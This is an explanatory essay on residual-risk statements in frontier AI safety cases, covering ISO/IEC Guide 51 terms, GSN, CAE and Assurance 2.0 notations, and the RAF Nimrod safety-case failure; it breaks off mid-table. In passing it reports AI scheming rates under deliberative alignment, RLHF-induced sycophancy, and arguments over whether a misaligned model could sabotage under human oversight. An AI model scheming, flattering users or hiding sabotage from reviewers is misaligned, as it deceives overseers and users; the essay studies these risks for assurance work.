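# Residual Risk Statements in AI Safety Cases: Stating Limits, Assumptions and Unknowns, and Who Signs for Them

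## What is residual risk, and where does it appear in a safety case?

Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. A safety case explains step by step, with evidence for each step, why a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. No set of safeguards removes every danger, so a complete safety case includes a residual risk statement, in which its authors describe what risk remains, how large they think it is, how sure they are, and under what conditions their estimate holds. Someone with authority then decides whether to go ahead on those terms. Engineers in nuclear power, defence and transport have worked this way for decades. Companies that build frontier AI systems, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, began to adopt the method around 2024.

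### Hazards, risks and safeguards

Much of the vocabulary comes from ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), or Guide 51, which two international standards bodies wrote for people who draft safety standards. (ISO/IEC confirmed the 2014 edition as current in July 2025.) The guide defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment, and a hazard as a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. That probability depends on how exposed people are, whether a hazardous event occurs, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the damage.

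A language model that has picked up detailed knowledge of nerve agents from its training text is a hazard in this sense, even if nobody ever asks it about them. The risk depends on who can access the model, how likely one of those people is to get usable instructions out of it, and how many people the result could kill. A safeguard is anything that lowers the probability or severity of harm. Guide 51's term is "risk reduction measure", which covers redesign, protective devices, training, supervision and information for users.

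Residual risk is the risk "remaining after risk reduction measures have been implemented", and ISO/IEC hold that every product and system has some. Their guide therefore uses "safe" in a narrower sense than ordinary speech does. It defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and tolerable risk as the level that society's current values accept in the given context, so a safe system still carries some risk. The guide advises drafters not to use "safe" or "safety" as an adjective where readers could take it for a promise, and to write "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet".

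*Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) points out that residual risk also differs from damage already done, because the term covers the potential for harm that remains after treatment. If a dangerous answer slips past a model's filters, that is an incident, whereas the residual risk is the possibility of such a failure, which existed before the incident.

*R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, tightens the definition further. It separates residual risk from inherent risk, which is what a system could do with its intended authority and exposure before anyone takes credit for the controls. Only controls with test evidence behind them count towards the reduction. Where the assessors cannot estimate what remains, they record that they abstain; they may not leave a blank that readers will take for zero. For deliberate misuse the framework gives a simple product:

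expected harm = P(attempt) × P(success, given an attempt and the controls) × expected severity of a success

A filter that halves the middle factor halves the expected harm only if attackers try as often as before. The number of attempts may change, because it depends on the system and its controls. The estimate therefore holds for the version and the level of attacker effort that the assessors tested. *R-BED* also lists separately the harm from a system that behaves exactly as intended, so a model can pass every test and still have residual risk to report.

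### From hazard to acceptance

Guide 51 sets out the work as a loop. The assessors identify what the system is for, what misuse they can readily foresee, and who will use it, including especially vulnerable people. They list the hazards at each stage of the system's life, through to disposal. They estimate the risk from each hazard and judge whether it is tolerable. If it is not, they add safeguards and estimate again, repeating this until the remaining risk is tolerable.

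The order of safeguards also matters. Changes to the design come first, then guards and protective devices, then instructions to the user. ISO/IEC's reason is that protection built into the design tends to keep working, whereas guards fail or people defeat them, and users do not always follow instructions.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, apply this thinking to a model's ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The hazard arises in pre-training, when a model learns from an enormous body of text, because some of that text concerns CBRN topics. Removing all of it would eliminate the hazard, but the dataset is too large for that, so the developer can only reduce the risk.

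The first safeguard in the example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's judgements of a model's answers to train it further. Some harmful requests still produce harmful content after RLHF, so the developer adds deliberative alignment, which trains the model to reason through written safety rules before it answers. The risk owner, the named person responsible for managing the risk, can then accept the remaining risk or put more resources into reducing it. RLHF can also increase sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and the owner in the example may choose to accept that increase.

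The sycophancy in that last step is a side effect of a safeguard and has nothing to do with weapons. Guide 51 warns that a measure against one risk should not create another intolerable one. The risk owner in this example therefore holds two residual risks, the harmful requests that get past both layers of training and the model's somewhat greater tendency to flatter. Feakins and colleagues offer the example as a basic illustration and quantify neither risk. A real risk owner would need some estimate of both, or a plain admission that none exists, to have anything definite to accept.

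How many times to repeat the loop depends partly on the effort involved. British safety regulation uses the principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", under which an owner may stop when the effort of a further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the gain. It also depends on who bears the risk, because the person who accepts it is often not among those who would suffer from it. The AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which *Acceptable Misalignment* draws on, stresses that residual risk falls on users and affected communities as well as on the organisation that deploys the system.

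### The remainder inside the argument

A safety case has claims, evidence and an argument. The top claim is that the system is acceptably safe, and narrower claims beneath it address particular hazards. The evidence consists of test results, analyses and records. The argument is the reasoning for why this evidence is enough to support the claims.

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, sketched how this might look for a large language model. Their top claim is that the model does not pose unacceptable risk, which they define as an annual probability of at least one in ten million of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. They argue that the model could not cause such an event even if it tried, because it falls short of certain capability "red lines". The evidence includes evaluation reports, expert consultations on where to draw the lines, and reports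 from outside testers who tried to elicit dangerous behaviour from the model. They meant the sketch as an illustration and did not vouch for its soundness.

An annual probability just under one in ten million would still satisfy the top claim, and that probability is residual risk. Buhl and colleagues also ask the developer to state the argument's scope, meaning the conditions under which it is valid, and to explain how confident they are in each claim. A residual risk statement brings these scattered elements together so that a decision-maker can compare the result with the level of risk they are prepared to tolerate.

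Most AI developers instead publish a system card, a document released with a model that describes its tests, capabilities and safeguards. A system card can contain much of the same evidence as a safety case, such as how often the model refused dangerous requests. A safety case must also include an argument that this refusal rate, in this setting, leaves the risk low enough. Buhl and colleagues likewise say that a collection of relevant information is not yet a safety case. Feakins and colleagues still find an implicit acceptance of risk in system cards and model releases. A company that publishes the card and releases the model has accepted whatever risk is left, even if nobody recorded the decision as an acceptance of risk.

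### Residual risks, assumptions, limitations and known unknowns

Residual risks, assumptions, limitations and known unknowns commit the authors to different things, but they are easy to confuse because each is an admission of some kind.

A residual risk is harm that may still happen with the safeguards in place. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported that deliberative alignment could cut scheming (the covert pursuit of goals the developer did not intend) from over 10% to under 1%. Feakins and colleagues suggest that the remaining scheming may count as residual risk for the developer to accept. The example is incomplete because the percentage gives only a probability, and risk as Guide 51 defines it also includes severity.

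An assumption is something the argument takes as true without proving it. In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming. The argument relied on Google's internal oversight of the model. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes what happened when a customer, RobotCorp, used that safety case as part of its own. The customer gets the model but not Google's oversight, so the claim no longer holds. Electropedia (2013), the International Electrotechnical Commission's vocabulary, distinguishes the residual risk after the designer's measures from the residual risk after the user has added theirs. A developer can estimate the risk that remains after its own measures without knowing much about the risk that will remain after the user's.

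A limitation is a stated boundary on what the evidence or the argument supports. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026), the same Google DeepMind case applies to "internal deployment", and its evidence comes from proxy tasks, which are tests that stand in for the real activity of concern. The case does not assess whether public release would be dangerous.

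A known unknown is a question the authors know they have not answered. Hilton and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, ended a 2025 paper on safety cases with an example, the question of how far current training methods reward deceptive behaviour. Nobody can yet express that as a probability. Listing the question lets the decision-maker know that the estimate of residual risk could change when someone answers it.

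People probably confuse these four terms because one subject can fall under all of them. Suppose a case relies on human reviewers to catch sabotage by a model. "Reviewers will catch it" is an assumption. "This case applies only where reviewers check every change" is a limitation. If nobody has measured how reviewers perform against a model that is trying to hide its sabotage, their performance is a known unknown. Once somebody has measured it, the sabotage that reviewers still miss is part of the residual risk. Safety engineers have notations that separate these kinds of statements. They call a specific reason to doubt a claim a "defeater".

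Residual risk can also include risks that nobody has identified, as noted in ISO Guide 73, an international risk vocabulary reproduced in BCMpedia's *Residual Risk*. The actual residual risk may therefore be larger than even a careful written statement of it.

### From nuclear power to frontier AI

The UK nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965 in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, according to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025). The change was part of a move away from detailed rules. A regulator would set the goal, and the operator, who knew the plant best, would have to show how it met that goal. British railways and offshore oil and gas followed after the King's Cross fire of 1987 and the Clapham rail crash and Piper Alpha explosion of 1988. Owners of high-rise housing came last, after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people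 in 2017. Safety cases also spread through defence and aviation. By 2014, three quarters of UK military aircraft had one written in the same graphical notation, according to figures that Feakins and colleagues cite.

The evidence for safety cases is weaker than their wide adoption might suggest. Habli and colleagues, who favour the method, acknowledge that industries adopted it because it looked sensible, without conclusive evidence that it works, and that it can become a paperwork exercise, as a review found after the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006.

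Interest in safety cases for frontier AI grew in 2024, when Buhl and colleagues proposed using them, the UK AI Security Institute adopted them as a research agenda, and developers began to mention them in their safety policies. One objection from established safety engineering came from Habli and colleagues. They observed that the new work examined a model's capabilities in isolation from any particular use, which they call "upstream" safety, while older work on AI safety cases dealt with specific products such as self-driving cars. Their BIG argument (for balanced, integrated and grounded) combines the two approaches, so that the case for a model supports the case for the system built around it.

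Feakins and colleagues object to the timing of most frontier AI safety cases, which come at the end of development and argue that a model is safe because tests found nothing seriously wrong. An aircraft is fit to fly because of engineering decisions throughout its development, and test flights are one check among many. A developer who starts the safety case at the end has no record of the residual risk that remained after each safeguard. OpenAI has since moved some way towards this position. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard.

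Developers still write and approve most of these cases themselves. Buhl and colleagues had pictured a developer writing the case, an independent party reviewing it, and a board or regulator deciding. The Google framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) says that "the appropriate governance function", which is part of the company, determines whether a safety case is adequate. Barrett and colleagues warn that confirmation bias and conflicting incentives can weaken cases that developers write themselves. They could not establish whether the Gemini 2.5 Pro case had played any part in the decision to deploy the model.

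Outside access grew in November 2026, when OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. They test models and safeguards, which is not the same as approving a safety case. The pilot appeared much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

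## Why does it matter that limits are stated and owned?

A residual risk statement helps only if the person who accepts the risk understands it. In the safety case for the Nimrod, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, the contractor left a large share of the hazards unresolved and did not tell the customer how many. The customer and its independent adviser signed off the work anyway. One of the unresolved hazards was a fire where fuel could reach a hot air duct, and two years later a fire of that kind killed 14 people.

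### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 was flying over Helmand Province in Afghanistan in support of NATO and Afghan troops. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry into the loss, described its last minutes in a 2013 speech, *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*. Within 90 seconds of mid-air refuelling, the crew had a fire warning from the bomb bay and a smoke warning from the elevator bay. They followed their emergency drills and turned towards Kandahar. Six minutes after the first fire warning, the aircraft exploded at about 3,000 feet. The crew could not have put the fire out, because it began in a part of the lower fuselage that they could not reach and had no automatic fire suppression.

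An RAF Board of Inquiry concluded that escaping fuel had probably caught fire on a hot duct in Nimrod XV230. Haddon-Cave then spent two years investigating the wider causes and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009), whose executive summary appears in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. He traced the danger to three design decisions. The manufacturers fitted the duct in about 1969, added a supplementary cooling pack in about 1979 and made air-to-air refuelling a permanent feature in about 1989.

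The flaws were therefore old by the time anyone wrote a safety case. New regulations made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft in September 2002, and work on the Nimrod's ran from 2001 to 2005. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did the first two phases, and the Ministry of Defence (MOD) team that looked after the aircraft did the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The safety case cost £400,000, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. Haddon-Cave believed that proper care at this stage would have exposed the fire risk and saved the aircraft.

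BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The two groups overlapped, and Hazard H73, the fire risk from the hot duct, was in both. For many of the unresolved hazards, the company only vaguely recommended further work. According to the Review, BAE Systems gave the impression at handover meetings in 2004 that it had completed the task, and deliberately did not disclose how much it had left undone. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, recalled that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

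The MOD team and QinetiQ both signed, although the MOD team had not read BAE Systems' reports carefully and QinetiQ had not read any of them. The MOD team then dealt with the outstanding hazards itself and rated H73 "Tolerable". In November 2004 a duct of the same type ruptured on another Nimrod, which Haddon-Cave thought should have been taken as a warning.

The Review assigned "substantial responsibility" to BAE Systems for work that was rushed and full of errors, and questioned the company's ethical culture because of what it had withheld. The MOD team also bore substantial responsibility because it had put a relatively junior person in charge of the project without enough supervision, had failed to involve the people who flew and maintained the aircraft, and had, in Haddon-Cave's phrase, "outsourced its thinking". QinetiQ bore less responsibility, for never clarifying its role and for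 sending someone inadequately briefed to the critical meeting. Haddon-Cave singled out eight people for significant criticism over the safety case, three at BAE Systems, three at the MOD and two at QinetiQ.

Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash* collects statements from both companies. BAE Systems responded that the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined", and QinetiQ promised to learn from the report.

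Haddon-Cave also examined the organisation above the people who signed. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of the Review, describes a logistics organisation ordered to cut its output costs by 20%. The MOD had abolished the post of Chief Engineer RAF and removed a tier of senior officers from the chain that delegated responsibility for airworthiness. Group Captain George Baber, who led the Nimrod team, said he felt "abandoned" when the tier above him was removed. Haddon-Cave accepted that these pressures partly explained the failures of Baber and a colleague, but did not excuse them. He also criticised two successive heads of defence logistics by name.

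### Safety cases as paperwork

Most people involved assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so the safety case became a box-ticking exercise. Haddon-Cave found the same attitude in military safety cases generally. The documents were too long, often because consultants needed to justify an invoice, and they gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Auditors checked whether the authors had followed the process but seldom whether the argument was sound.

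Haddon-Cave still called safety cases "invaluable" when used properly. He wanted the MOD to write them in-house, with a major role for front-line crews, and to rename them "Risk Cases" as a reminder that their purpose is to manage risk. He also endorsed advice from John McDermid and Tim Kelly, safety engineers at the University of York, that a case should argue that "the risks are controlled" and show where work remains, because systems normally enter service with limitations.

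The new name did not last because the MOD reviewed risk cases and rejected them, as Feakins and colleagues report. Other reforms lasted, and Defence Equipment & Support, the MOD's procurement arm, counts the creation of an independent regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, among the most significant. The regulator requires those accountable for risk to life to show in a safety case how they manage that risk. Yet it concedes in its *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)* that all too often the case is a store of evidence with no argument connecting it.

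### How a stated limit makes someone accountable

A stated limit lets people question or refuse a decision, but it has to reach the person deciding before the decision is made. If BAE Systems had opened the handover meeting by telling the others that 40% of the hazards were open, including a possible fire where fuel could reach a hot duct, somebody could have asked why or refused to sign. The MOD team would presumably have found the open hazards if it had read the reports carefully, so the information existed but played no part in the approval. Haddon-Cave blamed BAE Systems for not speaking up and the other two for not reading.

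A stated limit also creates work for someone. If an open hazard has a named owner and a deadline, other people can check whether the work is done, whereas "further work is required" assigns the work to nobody. An owner may still do the job badly. The MOD team took on H73 and got it wrong, but the rating could at least be traced to the people who gave it.

After an accident, the record shows what the decision-maker knew. Baber told the inquest that if his team had known in 2004 what it knew later, it would not have passed the Nimrod as safe to fly, according to a BBC report copied into the forum thread *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion (NOT condolences)*. A signed acceptance that listed H73 as open would have let the coroner compare his statement with what the team had been given. It would also have helped to distinguish a decision-maker who knew about the hazard and accepted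 it from one who did not know because the contractor kept quiet, and from one who had the document but did not read it. These people deserve different treatment, and an inquiry without such a record has to rely much more on memory.

If nobody states a limit, nobody can question it and nobody is responsible for dealing with it. Afterwards, everyone involved can say, perhaps truthfully, that they didn't know about it.

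A written warning is not enough if nobody has to answer it. In 1998 a review team reported that the Nimrod force was trying to maintain its usual level of activity with far fewer people and a smaller proportion of serviceable aircraft, and warned that this endangered safe standards. According to *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, the warning was dismissed at the time as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". No adequate action followed. But the warning and its dismissal were both on file, so Haddon-Cave could show eleven years later that the MOD had been told.

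One accident cannot prove the general argument. People study the Nimrod safety case because an aircraft blew up, and other safety cases may have had just as many open hazards without an accident following. The argument also concerns only what a record makes possible. It does not show that people decide more carefully when they have to sign, which is an empirical question.

### Objections to putting limits in writing

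Accountability requires only that the decision-maker and the reviewers see a system's limits, and they can read a fuller version than the public does. People often worry that published limits help attackers, and in AI the worry is reasonable, because a developer who writes that its filter misses a certain kind of request has told attackers what to try. Military safety cases already give the public a less complete version. The public can read a redacted copy of Tornado IPT's *Tornado Safety Case Report* (2004), even though the Tornado was an RAF combat aircraft whose weaknesses would have interested an enemy. The report's signature page omits names but gives the posts of the people who prepared, agreed and approved it. The approver was the air commodore who led the team.

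Anthropic has its own rules for redacting its public risk assessments. Under any such rules, the author usually decides what to cut and may be tempted to cut what is merely embarrassing, so someone outside the company needs to see the full text. In the Nimrod case, the information stayed hidden from the customer for reasons unrelated to security.

Lawyers may also object that a written doubt can be used in court as proof that the company knew of a risk. A cautious author will therefore prefer wording that commits the company to nothing. The Nimrod case gives this fear some basis, since the labels "Open" and "Unclassified" became central to the criticism of BAE Systems. However, the company's silence about those hazards damaged it further, and its vague recommendations of further work did not protect it. Not knowing the state of the hazards they signed for also did not help the five people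 at the MOD and QinetiQ whom Haddon-Cave criticised.

This suggests that vague wording protects authors less than they may hope, though an inquiry is not a court and none of this settles what a lawyer should advise. Whoever approves the case can also refuse vague wording by sending back any limit that has no owner or no indication of its size. In his 2013 speech, Haddon-Cave recommended what safety researchers call a "just culture", which holds people to account for what they do or fail to do without making blame the main purpose. Authors who expect to be treated fairly for admitting a doubt have less reason to state it vaguely.

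Listing too many caveats is the opposite failing, and it can come from the same fear. An author who lists every conceivable doubt can later claim to have mentioned the one that mattered, even though no reader could have picked it out. Haddon-Cave's complaints that safety cases were too long and treated large and small hazards alike support this objection. He also quoted Kelly's warning about safety cases that claim all identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated, then refer the reader to a hazard log that gives a less tidy account.

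A safety case should rank its limits and keep the list short. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, thought that a safety case need only identify the methods used and give the location of the details. By that standard, the few limits that could change the decision belong at the front, and the rest can go in an appendix. Ministry of Defence guidance includes the heading "Safety Case Caveats and their Removal", which implies that a caveat should come with some indication of what would allow its owner to remove it. If nobody could ever remove a caveat, and it would not change the decision even if it proved serious, it probably exists to protect its author.

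### Leveson's criticism

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is probably the most prominent critic of safety cases, according to *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025). Her papers include *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2016). One of her main objections is that safety cases are prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Someone asked to argue that a system is safe will collect reasons to think so. This matches Haddon-Cave's finding that safety cases were often self-fulfilling prophecies.

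Leveson suspects that the bias spreads to the regulator, as Andrew Rae explained in *NYTimes* (2014), a thread on a mailing list for safety engineers. A regulator who reads a well-made safety argument may adopt its writers' way of thinking and stop acting as their adversary. Peter Ladkin of the University of Bielefeld asked in reply why engineers who approve civil aerospace designs did not suffer from the bias too, if it was such a big problem. In *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, from the same list, a contributor reported that some companies present the same case for the same equipment under both systems, and that he saw no systematic bias.

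This reply is weaker than it looks, because even if it shows that safety cases are no worse than other forms of certification, both could have the same problem, and people who share a bias are badly placed to notice it. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who favour safety cases, reject some criticisms as based on false premises but call the risk of confirmation bias credible. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, cites research that found it "extremely difficult, or even impossible" to produce a safety case without this bias.

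If authors cannot rid themselves of the bias, somebody else has to counteract it. Reviewers should therefore try to show that the system is unsafe, and approve the case only if they fail. Kelly observed that building a safety case and challenging its assumptions take different skills, and that the second set is too often missing. Independence alone is not enough. QinetiQ was independent of BAE Systems, but it did not look for faults.

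*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes a more hostile reading of Google DeepMind's scheming case. Six external reviewers each spent about a day a week for three months searching the argument for defeaters and writing counter-cases, which are structured arguments against its claims. Google DeepMind had argued that a misaligned model would need the stealth of a top human to cause severe harm, partly because people under ordinary oversight cannot cause it. The reviewers looked for people who had caused such harm, and gave two examples that involved no stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 a bad software deployment cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in about 45 minutes.

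The CrowdStrike update is the stronger example. Its estimated losses of at least $2 billion in the UK alone exceed the $1 billion that the reviewers set as the financial threshold for severe harm, while Knight Capital's loss falls short of it. Both incidents were accidents, whereas Google's argument concerned deliberate sabotage, but the CrowdStrike update is enough to put the premise in doubt. The reviewers could challenge the premise because Google had published it. They had to set their own threshold because the safety case did not define "severe harm", and Google's definition in another paper, incidents that "significantly harm humanity", gave no figure.

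## How should assumptions, doubts and limits be written down?

Safety engineers often draw their arguments as diagrams so that a reviewer can find and challenge a single premise. Each claim has its own box, with anything it depends on marked beside it. The two main notations are Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) and Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE). Assurance 2.0, a method that builds on CAE, adds rules for recording doubts and deciding which may remain. A diagram has little room for detail, so each important assumption or doubt also needs a written entry with an owner and an expiry date.

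### Goal Structuring Notation

Researchers at the University of York developed GSN in the early 1990s. The current rules are in SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), which the Safety-Critical Systems Club publishes. A rectangle, known as a goal, holds a claim. A parallelogram explains how smaller claims support a larger one, and a circle refers to evidence. Other symbols show what the author takes for granted or has left out:

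- A context defines or limits the scope of a claim, for example by pointing to the list of hazards that the assessors found.
- An assumption is an "intentionally unsubstantiated statement", for example that the assessors found every credible hazard.
- A justification gives the author's reason for a claim or an approach, such as an industry standard that permits it.
- An undeveloped goal is a claim that the author has deliberately left without support. A hollow diamond under the rectangle marks it.

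The examples of a context and an assumption look alike, but the context only identifies the list of hazards, while the assumption is that the list is complete. If that assumption is false, the argument can fail even if it deals fully with every hazard on the list.

In GSN, contexts and assumptions apply to the whole argument beneath them, so the author states them once. A justification applies only to the element it is attached to. Authors can spread a large argument over several diagrams, and someone who opens only a lower one may never see an assumption made at the top.

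A limitation fits naturally into a context. A known unknown is harder to place, because a goal has to be a statement that is either true or false. The question "How well do reviewers catch hidden sabotage?" has to be written as "Reviewers catch hidden sabotage" with a diamond underneath, and anyone who overlooks the diamond will read it as a confident claim. Core GSN has no symbol for residual risk, but the 2021 standard includes an extension for recording challenges. In a formal vocabulary for GSN from fortiss, a German research institute, a defeater can challenge any element, including an assumption, context or justification.

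Guidance on wording is brief. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* asks for each goal, assumption and justification to be a single, unambiguous statement. Adelard, a safety consultancy that makes software for drawing safety-case diagrams, suggests using an assumption to show uncertainty or to mark something that another party must settle. Google DeepMind could have used an assumption to tell customers such as RobotCorp that they must provide their own oversight.

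### Side-claims in Claims, Arguments, Evidence

CAE also arranges claims in a tree with evidence at the bottom. Conditions on a reasoning step go into a side-claim, which must be true for the smaller claims to establish the larger one. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) gives the example of a claim that a test process is sound. Three smaller claims support it: the testers can reliably tell a right result from a wrong one, they follow a sound procedure, and they test the actual software. The side-claim is that nothing else could spoil the tests.

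In GSN's example, the statement that the assessors found every credible hazard is an assumption and needs no support. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, treat a very similar statement as a side-claim. They suggest supporting it with evidence that the assessors diligently applied a well-accepted method of hazard analysis. The safety case's author can also argue for a side-claim in a separate case or leave it as an explicit assumption. A GSN author could get the same result by turning the assumption into a goal and supporting it, but in CAE the question of how to justify such statements comes up at every step.

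While a case is incomplete, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend attaching a side-claim that reads "something missing here" to any step that does not yet work. The side-claim has no supporting evidence, so it stays in the diagram as a reminder until someone finds what is missing. This is probably the simplest way to record a known unknown in CAE.

### Assurance 2.0: building the positive case

Robin Bloomfield, of Adelard and City St George's, University of London, and John Rushby, of the research institute SRI International, wanted a case to be "indefeasible". A case is indefeasible when its authors have examined the doubts thoroughly enough to be confident that no remaining doubt would change the decision. Some doubts may stay in the case if its authors have consciously decided to leave them there.

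The positive argument comes first and is built from five standard kinds of step, such as splitting a claim about a system into claims about its components. Each step should be deductive, meaning that the larger claim must be true if the smaller claims and the side-claim are. If the smaller claims only suggest the larger one, the argument has a gap that may hide a safety flaw.

They then weigh the evidence. A test result may fit a claim and still give it little support, because the result could have been the same if the claim were false. One measure that Bloomfield and Rushby describe compares the two possibilities, where e is the evidence and c the claim:

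weight = [P(e if c is true) − P(e if c is false)] ÷ [P(e if c is true) + P(e if c is false)]

Suppose a safe system would pass a test 95% of the time and an unsafe one 90% of the time. The weight of a pass is 0.05 ÷ 1.85, or about 0.03, so a pass is almost no evidence that the system is safe. If an unsafe system would pass only 10% of the time, the weight rises to about 0.8. Bloomfield and Rushby do not generally recommend calculating the figure, and think rough ratings of low, medium and high are usually enough. Two of the Gemini 2.5 Pro reviewers tried weighing evidence this way. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, the exercise was valuable because it made them look at the evidence from different angles, but they could not directly use the results.

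Weighing can also expose loose wording, such as "the system passed N tests". Almost any system will eventually pass N tests if nobody counts the failures. Bloomfield and Rushby replace the phrase with "N successive failure-free demands and no other failures", which an unreliable system would be much less likely to achieve.

Safety case authors may also put a probability on the whole argument. Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend the two simple formulas they once used for this. Their 2025 paper, *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, presents a new method that takes account of how the safety case divides up each claim.

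### Assurance 2.0: searching for defeaters

The next step is to look for reasons why the case might be wrong. Anyone with a concern adds a doubt to the diagram and links it to the part they suspect, even if all they can say is "I think there is something wrong here". The claim then counts as unsupported. Someone has to investigate the doubt and either dismiss it or develop it into a more specific defeater with its own argument.

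An undercutting defeater shows that the evidence does not establish the claim, for example because the testers checked an earlier version of the system. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest finding more of both by asking a separate team to write a countercase, which argues that the system is unsafe and needs only one strong defeater to succeed.

If the investigation shows that the defeater is wrong, the authors refute it and can keep the exchange on file, so that a later reviewer with the same worry finds the answer. If the defeater is right, they have to change the argument, and possibly the system, unless the flaw is insignificant, in which case they may accept it as a residual doubt. A correct defeater usually leaves the original claim unsupported rather than false, because a system may be safe even if the argument for its safety is bad.

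*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies this to a case about misuse of an AI model for cyberattacks. One claim is that incident monitoring detects every novel attack within a day, and a defeater challenges the evidence for it. The developer must either defeat or mitigate the defeater or record it as a residual doubt, perhaps after changing the system or the case. Whoever approves the deployment then has to accept any recorded doubt as a residual risk.

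It is hard to know when to stop searching for doubts. Participants in the study *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) raised this problem and said that guidance on assessing confidence was missing or inadequate. Bloomfield and Rushby would stop when the case is indefeasible, but somebody still has to judge that no important doubt remains. The 2024 study also lists ratios based on counts of elements such as defeaters. An author could easily improve such a ratio by raising and refuting trivial objections.

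### Assurance 2.0: sorting the doubts that remain

Bloomfield and Rushby set residual doubts aside when they check whether an argument is sound, on the grounds that the consequences of these doubts are insignificant. Each doubt needs a justification showing that the chance of having misjudged it, combined with the worst that could follow, is below a threshold for concern.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, group these doubts by where they arise:

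- Doubts about deductiveness concern a gap in the reasoning. A system may be designed to survive two faults, for example, and could one day meet a third.
- Evidential doubts concern the evidence. If a code-checking tool raises alarms that people have to review, some of their decisions will be wrong.
- Interior doubts concern whether a reasoning step applies to this case. If the step itself may be wrong, the authors have to investigate, because the consequences could be too serious for a residual doubt.

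The safety case's writers could record the possible third fault as an assumption that no more than two will occur, with a probability attached. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to leave an unresolved defeater in the diagram, because it acknowledges the concern more openly. They also advise recording small doubts that affect many pieces of evidence. If the writers only lower their confidence a little in each piece, people may not notice how large the combined doubt is.

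Seriousness therefore has to be judged both singly and together, and Bloomfield and Rushby use four levels:

| Level | Meaning | What the authors do |
|---|---|---|
| Significant | One doubt exceeds the threshold by itself | Eliminate or mitigate it |
| Minor | One doubt is below the threshold, but many together might exceed it | Count them and limit the number: "10 might be OK, but not 100" |
| Manageable | A group of minor doubts is below the threshold in total | May accept the group |
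| Negligible | Even many doubts of this kind are below the threshold in total | May accept them |

Only manageable and negligible doubts may remain at the final assessment. The method supplies no threshold, so experts have to set one for each system and explain their choice.

The reviewer finishes with what Bloomfield and Rushby call a "sentencing statement". It gives a verdict on the system and declares, among other things, that the reviewer understands it, has actively explored doubts and has identified what evidence could disprove the case.

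Bloomfield and Rushby developed the method mainly for systems whose engineers can explain how they work, such as aircraft controls. They warn that anyone who writes a safety case after the system is built has to discover why it is safe, and that this may be impossible for AI because it has no design from which to work out the reasons. A safety case for a frontier model will therefore probably contain doubts too large to count as residual under these rules.

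### What an entry should contain

No single standard prescribes the ten fields below as a set. Some come from the notations and from Assurance 2.0. Others extend a published recommendation about whole safety cases to individual entries.

| Field | What to write | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Claim affected | The claim in the argument that this entry bears on | Assurance 2.0, in which each defeater points to part of the argument |
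| Statement | One sentence with one meaning | UK Ministry of Defence |
| Evidence | What supports the statement, or "none" | CAE and Assurance 2.0 |
| What fails if it is false | The claims and safeguards that would no longer hold | Synthesis |
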